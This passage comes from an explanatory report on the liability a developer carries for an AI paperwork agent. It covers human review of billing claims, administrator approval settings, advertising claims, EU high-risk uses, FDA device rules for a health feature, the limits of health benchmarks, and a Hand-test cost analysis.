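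Suppose the developer sells the agent only to hospital billing offices and advertises that it "drafts claims for your billing staff to check". The intended users are now trained people whose job includes checking, so the developer can rely on them to catch mistakes more than it could rely on a patient at home, but it still needs evidence that they do.

If the office sends 1,000 claims a month and the agent gets 10% wrong, clerks who catch 80% of the errors will let 20 wrong claims through. If the office then cuts staff because the agent is fast, and the remaining clerks catch only half the errors, 50 will get through. The developer should therefore test the agent and the clerks together, at the office's actual pace.

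Businesses can also control an agent centrally. OpenAI lets administrators choose which apps and actions its workspace agents can use. By default, a person must approve actions that change something, although whoever sets up the agent can alter this. Some personal accounts have an "Always allow" button that stops repeated requests, but members of managed workspaces can't use it to grant lasting permission. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe lists that administrators can use to control which websites Claude visits in Chrome. A billing office could use a similar list to limit the paperwork agent to its insurers' sites.

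The developer should record the default settings and who changed them, in case a jury has to divide the blame for an injury between the office and the developer.

The duty to prove claims barely changes, since the FTC has also acted over claims made to businesses and schools. The list of intended uses needs more care, because business customers adapt tools. For customers in the EU, the list should clearly rule out high-risk uses such as ranking job applicants, and the demonstration videos shouldn't show those uses.

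### A version with a health feature

Now suppose the consumer agent can also read a customer's lab results and list of medicines. This is realistic, since Anthropic gave some American subscribers a feature in January 2026 that reads health and fitness data from their phones. That month it also introduced a version for businesses that is ready for HIPAA, the American law on the privacy of health records. Such a product must meet privacy rules, but meeting them doesn't show that the agent's answers are medically correct.

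The developer should split the feature in two. Copying a list of medicines into a hospital's form is clerical work. Telling the customer which medicines to stop before an operation is a treatment recommendation to a patient, which the FDA regards as a device function. If the developer sells that function, the device rules on intended use and incident reporting apply to it directly rather than by analogy, and the developer may need authorisation before the sale.

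General health benchmarks would be weak support for either half. OpenAI reports length-adjusted scores of 64.7 for GPT-6 Astra and 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol on HealthBench Professional, a test of AI answers for clinicians. Astra's higher score is evidence of progress on that test, but it doesn't mean that 64.7% of patients would get the right advice. OpenAI also corrected Astra's health scores 19 days after publishing the system card, because it had misconfigured the evaluation. The paperwork developer should record its test settings so that it can find such errors and correct any advertisement based on them.

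The 300-task test is also too small to show that serious medication errors occur less than once in 1,000 tasks. For that, the developer would need about 3,000 tasks without such an error.

Physical injury changes the cost calculation as well. Suppose customers ask 10,000 questions a month about stopping medicines, one answer in 1,000 leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $200,000. The expected loss is $2 million a month. Even the confirmation screen that customers click through now passes the Hand test, because it costs $50,000 and prevents 5% of the loss, or $100,000. But the screen leaves $1.9 million of harm, and an injured customer could point out that blocking the questions would have prevented all of it. If a good answer is worth $25, blocking costs customers about $250,000 a month. The developer should let the agent copy the list of medicines into the form but have it refer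 questions about stopping medicines to the hospital.
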